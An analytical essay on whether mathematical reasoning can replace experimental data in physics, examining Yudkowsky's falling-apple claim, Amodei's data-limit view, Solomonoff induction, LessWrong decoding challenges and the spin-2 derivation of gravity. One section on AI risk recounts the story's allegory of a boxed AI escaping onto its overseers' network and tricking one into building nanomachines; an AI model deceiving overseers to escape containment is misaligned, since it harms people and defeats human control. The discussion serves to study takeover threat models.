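# Whether mathematical power can substitute for experimental data in physics

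## The claim, the objection and the four uses of data

Physicists learn about the world by measuring it and by working out mathematically what their measurements imply. Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that a superintelligence, a machine that reasons far better than any human, could work out the laws of nature from a few observations. Others reply that physics is short of data rather than clever people, so a better reasoner would soon run out of facts to reason about. The disagreement bears on how quickly an advanced AI could acquire new technology. It also touches on an old question in the philosophy of science, how far evidence settles which theory is true.

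### The falling apple

The central claim comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars start to change in brightness, one star per second, each by a factor of exactly 256. The timing looks regular only from Earth. People treat the changes as binary digits, and after about a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid resembling a picture.

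After years of analysis, the scientists have two main theories of the picture. It could be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows of the grid and see how well the students' models predict the other 224. A decade later a second grid arrives. It is consistent with small motions in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The third grid contains information about accelerations that requires a major revision of the equations. From the fifth onwards, the grids look almost exactly as the scientists expect.

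Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have invented general relativity (Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity as the curvature of spacetime) by the third frame of an apple's fall. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", the older and simpler account of motion and gravity, but the superintelligence would already be considering it directly. He adds that one frame might be enough if the superintelligence also saw how a blade of grass bends.

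Three frames are the fewest that can show an acceleration, although Yudkowsky does not spell this out. Two frames give two positions of the apple and so a speed. A third position gives a second speed, and the difference between the speeds is an acceleration, which a theory of gravity has to explain. LessWrong, an internet forum that now carries the story among Yudkowsky's older posts, later ran a series of notices for rereading them. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* makes a more modest claim, about finding principles "on the order of Galilean gravity", meaning that a falling body's distance grows as the square of the time. It is slightly careless in allowing only one or two frames for this, which are too few to show an acceleration.

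Yudkowsky writes that general relativity would be on the machine's list, not that the machine would know the theory to be true or even think it likely. His claim is therefore narrower than it is usually taken to be. He points out that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein used it, and that the laws of physics are not very complicated in an absolute sense. A mind that could search through simple mathematical laws would come across general relativity.

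The meaning of "on its list" is open to dispute. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who published a reply in April 2023, distinguishes inventing a theory from deducing it, observing that a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equations without deducing them. In the reply, titotal therefore takes Yudkowsky to mean that the frames would lead the machine to give Newtonian gravity a high probability and general relativity a decently high one. Yudkowsky's text does not commit him to that much, at least for general relativity. But titotal is right that a hypothesis under direct consideration must have some support beyond the fact that somebody could write it down. The fair reading lies between titotal's and the bare claim that the machine could write the theory down. Whether three frames could support even that depends on a calculation of how much an ideal reasoner could extract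 from them.

Yudkowsky accepts some limits. One more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity gives no information about it. He argues that these limits are extremely generous. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one possibility out of a million, and a single webcam frame holds far more than twenty bits. He measures human performance against Solomonoff induction, an idealised and uncomputable method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. He finds that his fictional civilisation of geniuses falls far short of it.

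However, Yudkowsky's own conditions require the bits to be informative about the question at hand. As titotal puts it, a better camera is of little use in a dark room with the lens cap on.

### The missing accelerator data

The best-known example of the opposing view is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, borrows the economic idea of the marginal return to a factor of production. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He suggests that we should similarly ask how much a task gains from more intelligence and what else it needs. The limits he lists on what intelligence can achieve include the speed of the outside world, the chaotic behaviour of some systems, human constraints such as laws, the laws of physics, and data.

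Amodei writes that "sometimes raw data is lacking and in its absence more intelligence does not help." His example is particle physics, which depends on accelerators, machines that speed up particles and smash them together. Particle physicists are ingenious and have produced a wide range of theories, but they have too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei thinks it is unclear that they would do drastically better if they were superintelligent, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

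That exception matters because the AI Amodei has in mind can order materials, direct experiments and control laboratory equipment. He finds it implausible that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, and equally implausible that it would add very little. In biology he expects AI to speed up the discovery of new measuring tools and techniques tenfold or more. Over longer periods, he thinks intelligence may get around a shortage of data by building instruments to collect more. He objects to thought *without* new data, but does so in a few sentences, as an illustration. He does not go through the open problems of particle physics to show that each one needs a new accelerator. Neither Yudkowsky's parable nor Amodei's example is yet much of an argument about physics.

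Amodei has kept to this position. New Savanna's *Claude's constitution and other matters AI* (2026) dates his *New York Times* interview with the columnist Ross Douthat to 12 February 2026. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* quotes a passage in which Amodei speaks of diminishing returns to intelligence and says of problems in biology that at some level "you just have to try things". Another reader there finds this view extremely overconfident, since nobody knows what a superintelligence could discover from existing data.

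### Why the answer matters for AI risk

The ending of Yudkowsky's story shows what worries him. The humans stand for an AI, and the aliens who sent the message stand for us. The aliens turn out to be slow and rather dim, and the humans, who think vastly faster, escape onto their computer network. The humans read a handful of the aliens' physics papers, then trick an alien into mixing the contents of vials that arrive by post, which gives them tiny self-assembling machines. This takes three of the aliens' days from when they first speak to the humans.

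If thought can replace experiment to that degree, keeping an AI inside a computer adds very little safety, because reasoning alone could give it physical capabilities that nobody else has. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, counts bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the dangers of very rapid AI progress, along with technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated. If thought cannot replace experiment, the pace of development depends on laboratories and on how long experiments take, and other people would have more chance to notice what was going on.

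But the humans in the story still rely on experiments. They read the results of experiments the aliens had already done, and they get what they need from the aliens' laboratories. Superior thought lets them learn more from each result. A real AI with access to scientific literature would start from a similar position and would not need to rediscover general relativity from a falling apple.

The technologies on Forethought's list don't obviously require new fundamental laws either, so the question is whether a reasoner who knows the laws can skip the experiments. One commenter under *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* asks what it means, in principle, to need an experiment if our best laws of physics fit on a postcard. The commenter argues that once experiments have established the laws, they mostly save computation. Another replies that the laws tell you how things develop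 but not how they start, so even with unlimited computing power you would have to find out what a dog is before you could say anything useful about it. Computing power is also limited. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* grants that the Standard Model, the accepted quantum theory of all known particles and forces except gravity, may well describe every detail of a working nanobot. In practice nobody can simulate a large system with it, so engineers use rougher models and check them by experiment. A superintelligence might simulate such systems much better than we do, but its simulations would have to be better by a very wide margin before it could stop checking them by experiment.

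Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares make a more careful forecast on the website of their book about superintelligence. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they concede that it is hard to say which technologies such a machine would unlock, but think it is easier to say that its technology would run close to the physical limits. That may be so, but the forecast leaves open how many experiments the machine would need to get there. There is surprisingly little work on that question. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* complains that almost nobody is trying to estimate how long very capable AI would take to develop particular technologies.

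### What data do for a theory

Much of the disagreement comes from treating data as if they had only one use. Data have at least four uses in science, and a reasoner might be able to do without them for one but need them for another.

Data can suggest a hypothesis. A baker whose dough rises higher on hot days begins to suspect that warmth speeds up yeast.

One use of data is to choose between hypotheses. Suppose a car will not start, and the driver thinks that either the battery is flat or the tank is empty. She switches on the headlights and they shine brightly, so she checks the tank.

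Data can determine the constants in a law. For example, a visitor who knows that a city's taxis charge a flat fee plus a rate per kilometre can work out both amounts from two receipts for trips of different lengths, but she could not work them out by reasoning alone.

Data can also reveal phenomena that nobody had thought of. For example, a couple who set up a camera to find out whose cat is digging up their tulips might discover that a badger is doing it.

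The taxi fares are a simple case of what physicists call free parameters, which are numbers in a theory that the theory does not predict and that somebody has to measure. Newton's law of gravity has one, *G*. The law gives the force between two masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* as *F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², but it does not specify the value of *G*. Physicists obtained a value from Henry Cavendish's eighteenth-century experiment, in which a heavy ball pulled very slightly on a smaller one. As titotal stresses, nobody makes a measurement like that by accident. Cavendish needed a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

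The car shows how data choose. Suppose that before touching the headlights the driver gives the flat battery a probability of 80 per cent and the empty tank 20 per cent. These are her priors, the probabilities she gives to the hypotheses before seeing the data in question. Each hypothesis in turn gives some probability to what she then sees, and that probability is its likelihood. Say that bright headlights have a likelihood of 5 per cent if the battery is flat and 95 per cent if the tank is empty. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, tells her to multiply each prior by its likelihood and compare the results:

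flat battery: 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04
empty tank: 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19

The empty-tank hypothesis now has 0.19 of a total of 0.23, or about 83 per cent. One glance has overturned a strong prior because the two hypotheses made very different predictions about what she would see. When Yudkowsky calls his superintelligence "Bayesian", he means that it reasons in this way, with a vast number of hypotheses and without mistakes.

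Now suppose that two hypotheses give the same likelihood to everything the reasoner sees. Each observation then multiplies both priors by the same number, so their ratio never changes, however long she watches and however clever she is. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that several incompatible theories fit all the available data. For example, the falling apple's steady acceleration might come from a planet's gravity, but titotal lists other explanations that fit as well. The camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything above it. More frames of the apple would not settle whether there is a spaceship, though a look out of the window probably would.

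A reasoner whose only data is the apple has to rely on her priors, and the case for the power of pure thought depends heavily on them. If the true laws of nature are also the simplest, a preference for simple laws will often lead her to the right answer before the decisive measurement is made. Otherwise, she will be wrong and have no way to find out.

Yudkowsky and Amodei contradict each other less than it first appears. The apple claim is about suggesting hypotheses, while Amodei's example is about choosing between them when physicists have more theories than they can test. One could accept both. They conflict over how much can be learned from existing data. If Yudkowsky is right about how much evidence goes to waste, the records of past experiments might already favour one of the rival theories, and a good enough reasoner would see it. Amodei assumes in his example that they do not, which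 would be true if the rivals all gave those records nearly the same likelihood. Which of them is right may well differ from one problem in physics to the next. The apple claim also does not cover constants or surprises. A machine that had general relativity on its list of hypotheses after three frames would still need a value for *G*, and could still encounter something it did not expect.

Formal results about inference and mathematical consistency limit what thought could do in any of these roles. The history of physics includes cases where thought succeeded and cases where it failed. More direct evidence comes from controlled tests of AI systems, AI's work in physics since 2025, and physicists' own reports.

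## What an ideal reasoner could learn from three frames of video

Yudkowsky's apple claim is about a reasoner that wastes almost none of its data. His standard for this is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. No computer can carry out the method in full, but a theorem limits how badly a reasoner using it can predict. That theorem and some school physics are enough to work out most of what such a reasoner could learn from three frames of a falling apple.

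### How Solomonoff induction works

The reasoner receives a string of binary digits, such as the output of a webcam, and tries to predict the next digit. Its hypotheses are all the programs in a fixed programming language. Before any data arrive, it gives each program a weight of 2^−*L*, where *L* is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. As digits arrive, it discards the programs whose output doesn't match them. To predict the next digit, it compares the total weight of the remaining programs that print 1 next with the total weight of those that print 0. Some programs output probabilities instead, and the reasoner follows Bayes' rule by multiplying each one's weight by the probability it gave to the digits that arrived.

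Suppose the digits so far are 010101 and only two programs matter: a 10-bit program that prints 01 over and over, and a 16-bit program that prints 010101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 64 times the weight of the longer one, so the reasoner assigns a probability of 64/65, or about 98 per cent, to the next digit being 0. If it is 0, that rules out the longer program.

Solomonoff later proved that this procedure works well whenever the data come from a process that some program can describe. Let *p* be the true probability that the next digit is 1, and *q* the probability that the reasoner gives it. Square the difference, add up the squares over every digit the reasoner will ever see, and take the average over the ways chance might turn out. Then

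expected total of (*q* − *p*)² ≤ *K* ln 2 / 2 ≈ 0.35 *K*

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process. For a process with a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most about 347, however long the data run. Over a million digits, that is an average of less than 0.0004 per digit.

The proof starts from the fact that the true process is among the hypotheses, with a starting weight of at least 2^−*K*. The probability the reasoner assigns to any string of data is therefore at least 2^−*K* times the probability that the true process produces it, so the reasoner's log-probability is lower by at most *K* bits in total (*K* ln 2 in natural logarithms). By a standard inequality, the squared error on each digit is at most half the expected shortfall in natural log-probability on that digit, and summing over the digits gives the bound.

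This guarantee covers only the reasoner's predictions of the digits it goes on to receive, not whether it identifies the true law. If two programs predict the same data, the data never change the ratio of their weights. If one is 10 bits longer, it starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight and stays at that ratio, even if it is the true one. The bound also doesn't limit when the errors occur, so all of them might occur in the first three frames.

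The choice of programming language can also make a large difference early on, when the reasoner is still relying mostly on its priors, because translating a program into another language adds a fixed number of bits. Those extra bits matter little over a long run of data.

### Measuring the apple

Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers 1 mm of the apple's path. Call the apple's positions in the three frames *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, and the time between frames Δ*t*. The apple moves *y*₂ − *y*₁ in the first interval and *y*₃ − *y*₂ in the second. The difference between these distances depends on the acceleration *g* but not on the apple's starting speed:

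*y*₃ − 2*y*₂ + *y*₁ = *g*(Δ*t*)² = 9.81 × (1/30)² ≈ 0.011 m

The signal is therefore about 11 mm, or 11 pixels. If each position is uncertain by one pixel and the errors are independent, the error in the combination is √(1 + 4 + 1) mm, or about 2.4 mm. Three frames then give *g* to within roughly 20 per cent. An ideal reasoner would do better by using the brightness of the many pixels along the apple's edge to locate the apple more precisely. If it could locate the apple to within a hundredth of a pixel, it would know *g* to within about 0.2 per cent.

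That is enough to rule out some hypotheses. If the error is again one pixel and errors follow a bell curve, a measured value of 11 mm is about 20,000 times as likely if the apple accelerates at 9.8 metres per second per second as it is if the apple moves at constant speed. Even a vaguer hypothesis that allowed any value from 0 to 100 mm would make the measurement more than 1,000 times as likely as constant speed does.

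However, three positions cannot show that the acceleration is constant. They are just enough to fix a starting position, a speed and an acceleration, so testing the formula requires a fourth frame. In *That Alien Message*, the fourth grid adds little because changes in acceleration turn out not to matter much in the aliens' physics, but the scientists need that grid to learn this.

The reasoner also doesn't know that a pixel covers 1 mm or that a frame lasts a thirtieth of a second. It has measured only an acceleration of 11 pixels per frame per frame. To turn that into a value of *g*, it would have to work out the picture's scale and the frame rate from something else in view.

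Newton's theory also predicts that gravity weakens with distance from the Earth's centre, by about three parts in ten million per metre near the ground. Filming the apple a metre higher up would therefore shrink the 11 mm by about 3 nanometres, or roughly 1/300,000 of a pixel. Even if positions were measured to a hundredth of a pixel, the effect would be several thousand times smaller than the error.

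General relativity changes Newton's prediction by even less. At the Earth's surface, the fractional correction is of order *GM*/*Rc*², or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, where *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius and *c* is the speed of light. For 11 mm, that is less than a hundredth of a nanometre, under a tenth of the width of an atom. Even if the reasoner could detect the correction, it could not use it. It has no independent value for the Earth's mass, so it has to fit *g* to the data, and a constant correction to *g* becomes part of the fitted number.

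The reasoner can learn from the apple's motion that the apple accelerates, and roughly how fast. It cannot use the motion to favour a planet's gravity over an accelerating spaceship, or Einstein's theory over Newton's, because the hypotheses in each pair give the three positions almost exactly the same likelihood. As far as the motion goes, their relative probabilities are the same after the third frame as before the first, and only the prior can rank them.

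The weight of general relativity relative to Newton's theory depends on the lengths of their shortest programs. If the program for general relativity is 20 bits longer, the theory has about a millionth of the weight of Newton's, and if it is 100 bits longer, about 10⁻³⁰. The theory stays on the list in both cases, because a Solomonoff reasoner's list includes every computable hypothesis before it has seen any data. The apple claim is therefore true but trivial for that reasoner. It is substantial only for a machine that must choose which theories to spend time on. The third frame would at least give such a machine a reason to start looking at theories in which things accelerate.

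### Isolation, simpler rivals and fake apples

titotal reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, starting from what an experimenter would have to do. Newton's law is about masses attracting each other, so the natural way to find it in a video would be to look for two apples drifting together. titotal considers two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, and puts the force between them at about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons. That is right to the accuracy needed (a more exact figure is 2.7 × 10⁻¹²). The acceleration in the essay is also given as 2 × 10⁻¹², in metres per second per second, and this is wrong. Dividing the force by 0.1 kg gives about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹, more than ten times as much.

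The error also affects the other figures. Left alone in empty space, the apples would collide after about 30 hours, not five days. In ten seconds each would move a little over a nanometre, not a tenth of a nanometre. The argument still holds by a wide margin, because over three frames each apple would move less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. titotal estimates the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 newtons, about seven billion times the gravitational pull.

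Averaging over a vast number of videos would cancel only the random effects of the wind, and titotal points out that wind isn't perfectly random. Two apples near each other change the flow of air around them, perhaps in a way that pushes them very slightly together, and averaging can't remove an effect that always points the same way. The reasoner would have to remove the air or know enough about air to subtract its effect. A video of falling apples gives it no way to remove the air and very little help in calculating the effect.

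The video seems to count against Newtonian gravity. Both apples accelerate downwards at the same rate, and neither moves visibly towards the other. To explain this by mutual attraction, the reasoner has to suppose that there is an off-screen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in the picture. The accelerating-spaceship explanation needs no such object, and neither does a rule that things accelerate downwards unless something stops them. Even a reasoner that settled on attraction would have no evidence that it falls off as the square of the distance rather than the cube, since the apples' distance from the Earth's centre hardly changes.

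I think titotal makes too much of the size of the unseen object.

A Solomonoff reasoner penalises long descriptions rather than large objects, and "10²⁵ times heavier" is a short description, so the reasoner would not rule out a planet. Some of titotal's readers on LessWrong also thought that a mind used to imagining a world beyond the edge of the picture would soon think of planets. But the rule "everything accelerates downwards" is even shorter and fits the frames equally well.

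General relativity would be even harder to infer, according to titotal. The observations that favoured it over Newton's theory, such as the slow drift of Mercury's orbit, needed telescopes and very precise records. The blade of grass doesn't help much either. Its curve depends on its weight, its density and the forces that hold it upright, and those forces come from structures inside the plant that a webcam cannot record. With so many unknowns, a wide range of laws could produce the same curve.

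titotal ends with a trick. The essay opens with pictures of an apple and some grass, and invites readers to think about how a superintelligence might get from them to general relativity. Both pictures turn out to be computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner that confidently inferred general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the process that drew them. This also weakens the idea that apples might somehow be impossible without general relativity, since pictures of apples clearly aren't.

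titotal does not conclude that intelligence is of little use. The essay allows that an AI could work out the laws of physics far faster than people did if it had the same information, and that no real AI would be as starved of data as the one in the example.

### The replies

In one reply, a LessWrong reader guessed that general relativity or a quantum field theory would fit into less than a kilobyte of code, while images can run to megabytes. This is fair as a comparison of size. A modest webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, holds about 7.4 million bits, so three frames hold about 22 million, compared with 8,000 in a kilobyte.

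But most of the 22 million bits record where the leaves are, how the light falls and how noisy the sensor is, and very few are evidence for a particular law. The preference for acceleration over constant speed, at more than 1,000 to 1, amounts to about 10 bits. The apple's motion provides practically no evidence for Einstein over Newton. A Solomonoff reasoner favors a law only if the law shortens the description of the data by more than its own length.

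A better reply is that the optical effects in the frames are more informative than the apple's fall. Light bends in the water drops on the apple, shadows show where the lamp or the sun is, and a cheap lens spreads the colours slightly at the edges. Several readers suggested that a superintelligence would study these effects first. It might get from light to the equations of electromagnetism, then to special relativity (Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time), and finally to gravity. This path is more plausible than starting from the apple's acceleration, and closer to the one Einstein took.

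A webcam discards most of the information in the light. It records three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which are far too few to reconstruct a spectrum. titotal adds that even a good spectrum would be of limited use to a reasoner that didn't know what temperature was, because the glow of a hot object depends on its temperature. A spectrograph would provide much better evidence than a webcam, but someone would have to build it and take measurements with it.

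Other readers argued from the existence of the apple. A world of purely Newtonian particles would probably not contain stable solids, living things or anyone to take the picture. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could simulate every possible universe with simple laws and see which ones produce apples and cameras. *That Alien Message* describes this as the theoretical limit, with the reasoner looking for universes that contain an Earth on which the observed data appear. The method works even if the pictures are fake, since somebody had to make them, and the reasoner can look for laws that allow people who make pictures of apples.

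This seems right as an argument about Solomonoff induction, but it relies even more on the prior and requires computing power that nobody could have. Yudkowsky himself says that he would bet, though not at very extreme odds, that not even a Bayesian superintelligence will come close to using its sensory information efficiently. The theoretical limit is not much of a guide to what a machine that somebody could build would find.

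The remaining reply is that Yudkowsky claimed only that the machine would consider general relativity, and that titotal should not treat Newton's theory as the default. The apple's motion fits both theories, and general relativity might look just as simple to a mind that had spent a long time on the mathematics of curved spaces. One reader added that a machine that already had quantum field theory would find general relativity more natural than Newton's theory, because a force carried by a massless spin-2 particle has to behave like Einstein's gravity at low strength.

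In the discussion that followed, the sceptics objected that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, and that anybody simulating an apple in a room would use neither theory and just give everything the same constant downward acceleration. The reader answered that ease of simulation is the wrong test. Solomonoff induction weights programs by their length, regardless of how long they take to run, and the equations of general relativity are short once the geometry has been defined. How much length the geometry adds depends on the programming language, so with three frames of data there is no neutral way to say which theory is simpler. The sceptics' best point was that general relativity looked simple to Einstein partly because he already had electromagnetism and special relativity to fit it to. Those theories rested on a great deal of experiment, and a machine with three frames would not have them.

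### The cost of explaining the camera

A law of physics does not predict pixels by itself. A complete hypothesis also needs a bridge rule, which connects the law to the observer's raw data. For the apple video, this rule has to specify that there is a camera, where it is pointing, how its lens forms an image, how its sensor turns light into numbers, and in what order the numbers arrive. The hypothesis also has to describe the scene, including the apple, the planet and the light source. One reader of titotal's essay pointed out that all this would take far more bits to state than the law of gravity.

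A Solomonoff reasoner penalises every bit of a program equally, whether the bit belongs to the physical law or to the bridge rule that connects the law to the video. It may therefore prefer a clumsy law with a simple bridge rule to an elegant law with a complicated one. For example, a program could describe a grid of coloured cells with a red patch that moves down it, 11 cells further each time. This is poor physics, but the program doesn't have to describe a camera, a planet or a third dimension. After three frames, it may well be shorter than any program that contains the true laws.

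A program without real physics would lose its advantage as the reasoner saw more of the world, because it would need a new clause for the shadow, another for the way the apple bounces, and more for rain, smoke and reflections in a window. A program with real physics needs a lot of code at the start but little more for each new phenomenon. Variety in the data therefore favors the true laws much more than the number of frames does. A few minutes of video of someone cooking dinner might be better evidence for them than a thousand hours of falling apples.

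Another reader thought bridge rules were less of a problem, and guessed that they might fit into a megabyte and that a gigabyte of video might be enough to find the laws. Solomonoff's bound gives a rough check on this guess. If the whole process takes a megabyte to describe, *K* is about 8 million bits and the total squared error is at most 2.8 million. Averaged over the 22 million bits in three frames, that is at most about 0.13 per bit. The guarantee is close to worthless at that stage, because a reasoner that learned nothing and gave every bit a probability of one half would have an error of at most 0.25 per bit.

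A gigabyte of uncompressed video from the same webcam lasts about 36 seconds. The average error allowed over that many bits is below 0.0004, which is very good prediction. So the reader's guess is reasonable if the aim is to predict the video and a megabyte is enough for the bridge rule and the scene. But the program that predicts the video best may not contain general relativity, since 36 seconds of video from one room would give the reasoner little reason to prefer that theory to Newton's.

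### Puzzles made to look like alien messages

Members of LessWrong have tried to test some of this on themselves. In June 2022, after an argument on the forum about whether anyone could infer physics from a video frame, one member posted a binary file and asked the others to find a short program that would generate it. They could work together and had about two weeks, but they solved it in two days.

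The file held 2,095 numbers. Participants first noticed that when they read it in a standard 64-bit format for decimal numbers, every value lay between about −4 and 4.2. The opening values were simple, such as 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. Many numbers were immediately followed by their negatives, and some were exactly half an earlier number. From these clues one participant worked out how the original program generated the file. The program keeps a queue of numbers and reads from the front. If the next two numbers, *a* and *b*, are both smaller than 2 in size, it adds *ab* + 1, *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* to the end of the queue. Otherwise it takes one number and adds half of it. The participant's own version of the program reproduced the file exactly.

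The organiser counted this as a point in favour of intelligence, but agreed that the puzzle had been too easy. A sceptic whose arguments had helped to prompt the contest complained that the encoding was trivial. He had argued that unknown files are hard to decode because the same bits can have many meanings, and he had specifically excluded standard formats. The organiser noted another weakness: the file contained everything the program had computed, whereas a scientist gets a few measurements from a much larger system. In effect, contestants had to find a law but almost no bridge rule.

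A harder sequel, *Challenge*, used a program of similar length built from whole-number arithmetic and basic logic. The program took nearly ten minutes to run, and most of its intermediate steps left no obvious trace in the output. Its author expected the puzzle to be extremely hard and would have been "shocked" if anyone had solved it. The discussion under the post contains no solution. The two puzzles would be about equally difficult for a Solomonoff reasoner, since the programs are about equally long, but the sequel was much harder for people with ordinary computers. The laws of physics could likewise be short and still be impossible for anyone to find by searching, and Yudkowsky's remark that physics is not very complicated does not address this difficulty.

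*Eavesdropping on Aliens* presented a test closer to the webcam example. The sceptic took an image, put it into an invented sensor format with its own headers and error checks, added noise, and posted the resulting 2.1-million-byte file. He was testing another member's expectation that the best way to compress such a file would be to model the scene that produced it. A participant opened the data in an image editor, tried different widths, and within about an hour and a half recognised a lump of crystallised bismuth. He then worked out almost all of the format, including the formula for the noise.

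Understanding the format helped surprisingly little with compression. A general-purpose program that knew nothing about the file reduced it to 760,584 bytes. The participant's purpose-built method reduced it to 712,439 bytes, not counting the headers, or about 6 per cent smaller. Roughly 465,000 of those bytes were noise that he could not compress without cracking the random-number generator. His method contained no model of the bismuth. He thought that a three-dimensional model might save more bytes than it took up if there were dozens or hundreds of photographs from different angles, but not with only one. The member who had made the original claim withdrew his prediction that he could beat the best general-purpose compressors.

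This is useful evidence about single images, although the noise was artificial and the picture had already lost detail to photo compression. It supports the point about bridge rules, since describing the object did not save enough data in a single view to make up for the length of the description. The participant's quick success is weaker evidence about alien physics, because he already knew what bismuth looks like and could find the original photograph with an image search.

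Outside LessWrong, an art project called A Sign in Space ran a similar experiment on a larger scale. Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?* describes it as the work of an artist, a programmer and a scientist. In May 2023, a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted their simulated alien message to Earth. According to the European Space Agency's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), an online community of 5,000 people took ten days to extract the message from the radio signal. Working out what it meant took longer. After days of running simulations, Ken and Keli Chaffin, an American father and daughter, found that the message contained movement, which suggested cells and living things. The Chaffins were looking for a meaning that other people had put in the message, and those people could tell them when they had found it.

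## What mathematical consistency fixes and what it leaves to measurement

A reader of titotal's essay argued that quantum field theory, the framework that combines quantum mechanics with special relativity, makes general relativity look more natural than Newton's law. The argument relies on a theorem from the 1960s, which shows that if gravity comes from the exchange of a massless particle with a spin of 2, then at low energies it has to behave as Einstein described. This is probably the best example of mathematics substituting for experiment.

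Spin is a particle's built-in angular momentum, which comes in fixed steps. The photon, which carries electric and magnetic forces, has spin 1. The graviton, the supposed carrier of gravity, would have spin 2, but nobody has detected one. The mass of the carrier sets the range of a force. A force with a heavy carrier dies away over a tiny distance, while one with a massless carrier reaches across the solar system.

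### Why gravity pulls on everything alike

The first half of the argument comes from Steven Weinberg's *Photons and Gravitons in S-Matrix Theory* (1964). The paper uses the S-matrix, which lists an amplitude for every possible outcome of every collision. An amplitude is a number whose squared size gives a probability. Weinberg assumed that the amplitudes obey special relativity and have the usual mathematical form when a particle travels freely between two interactions. He also assumed that photons and gravitons are massless, with spins of 1 and 2 respectively.

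Take any collision, and suppose that it also gives off a photon of very low energy. The amplitude for the collision then gets multiplied by a sum over all the particles that go in or come out:

Σ ± *Q*ᵢ (*p*ᵢ·*ε*)/(*p*ᵢ·*q*)

Here *Q*ᵢ is the strength with which particle *i* emits photons, which is its electric charge. *p*ᵢ is the particle's energy and momentum taken together, *q* is the photon's, and *ε* is the photon's polarisation. The sign is plus for outgoing particles and minus for incoming ones.

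Two observers moving at different speeds have to agree on the probability. But the polarisation of a massless particle has a peculiarity. In going from one observer's description to the other's, *ε* can pick up an extra multiple of *q*. The observers agree only if this extra piece contributes nothing. Putting *q* in place of *ε* turns every fraction into 1, which leaves

Σ ± *Q*ᵢ = 0

So the total charge that comes out equals the total charge that went in. Weinberg derived this conservation law rather than assuming it.

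For a graviton, the polarisation combines with two copies of *p*ᵢ instead of one. The same substitution removes one copy and leaves the other:

Σ ± *κ*ᵢ *p*ᵢ = 0

where *κ*ᵢ is the strength with which particle *i* emits gravitons. Energy and momentum already obey a conservation law of their own, Σ ± *p*ᵢ = 0, and both equations have to hold in every collision. Suppose particles A and B bounce off each other, and A passes an amount *k* of energy and momentum to B. The graviton equation then says that *κ*_A *k* = *κ*_B *k*. Unless nothing passed between them, *κ*_A equals *κ*_B. The same goes for any other pair, so gravity couples to every kind of particle with the same strength.

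This is the equivalence principle, the fact that a hammer and a feather fall at the same rate in a vacuum. Einstein started from it. The *TASI Lectures on Scattering Amplitudes* (2017) derive it in the same few steps, without his thought experiment about an elevator in space.

With a spin of 3, two copies of *p*ᵢ remain in the equation. If A and B approach with equal and opposite momenta, one part of the equation requires their couplings to be equal and opposite. Another part requires the coupling times the energy to be the same for both particles. Energies are positive, so both couplings must be zero, and a massless particle of spin 3 cannot produce a long-range force. *Old and New No Go Theorems on Interacting Massless Particles in Flat Space* (2012) combines Weinberg's result with a later theorem to reach the stronger conclusion that massless particles with a spin above 2 cannot interact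 with anything affected by gravity, and that there can be only one kind of interacting massless graviton.

According to *Matter Couplings and Equivalence Principles for Soft Scalars* (2019), Weinberg's proof relies on a technical assumption that interactions among three gravitons take the form they have in general relativity. In a derivation of general relativity, this looks like assuming part of the answer, but a different argument justifies the assumption.

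### Why gravity acts on itself

Stanley Deser, another American physicist, gave a short version of that argument in *Self-Interaction and Gauge Invariance* (1970). Start with the simplest equation for a massless spin-2 field *h*, and let matter be its source:

*D*(*h*) = *κT*

*D*(*h*) is a particular combination of second derivatives of the gravitational field *h*, and *T* is the energy and momentum of matter. Because of the form of *D*, the equation can be true, whatever *h* is, only if matter conserves its energy and momentum without exchanging any with the field. But a falling apple gains kinetic energy from the gravitational field, so the equation contradicts the motion it is supposed to describe.

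The remedy is to count the field's own energy and momentum as part of the source. That adds a term to the equation. The new term changes the field's energy, so the source needs another correction, and so on forever. The sum of this infinite series is Einstein's equation. Other physicists had followed this route before Deser, but he found variables in which one extra term is enough to give the full equation.

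The calculation starts in flat spacetime, but it ends with all matter moving exactly as it would in a curved spacetime whose geometry depends on *h*. No measurement can reveal the original flat spacetime. The equivalence principle also follows, because the field has to couple to every form of energy, including its own.

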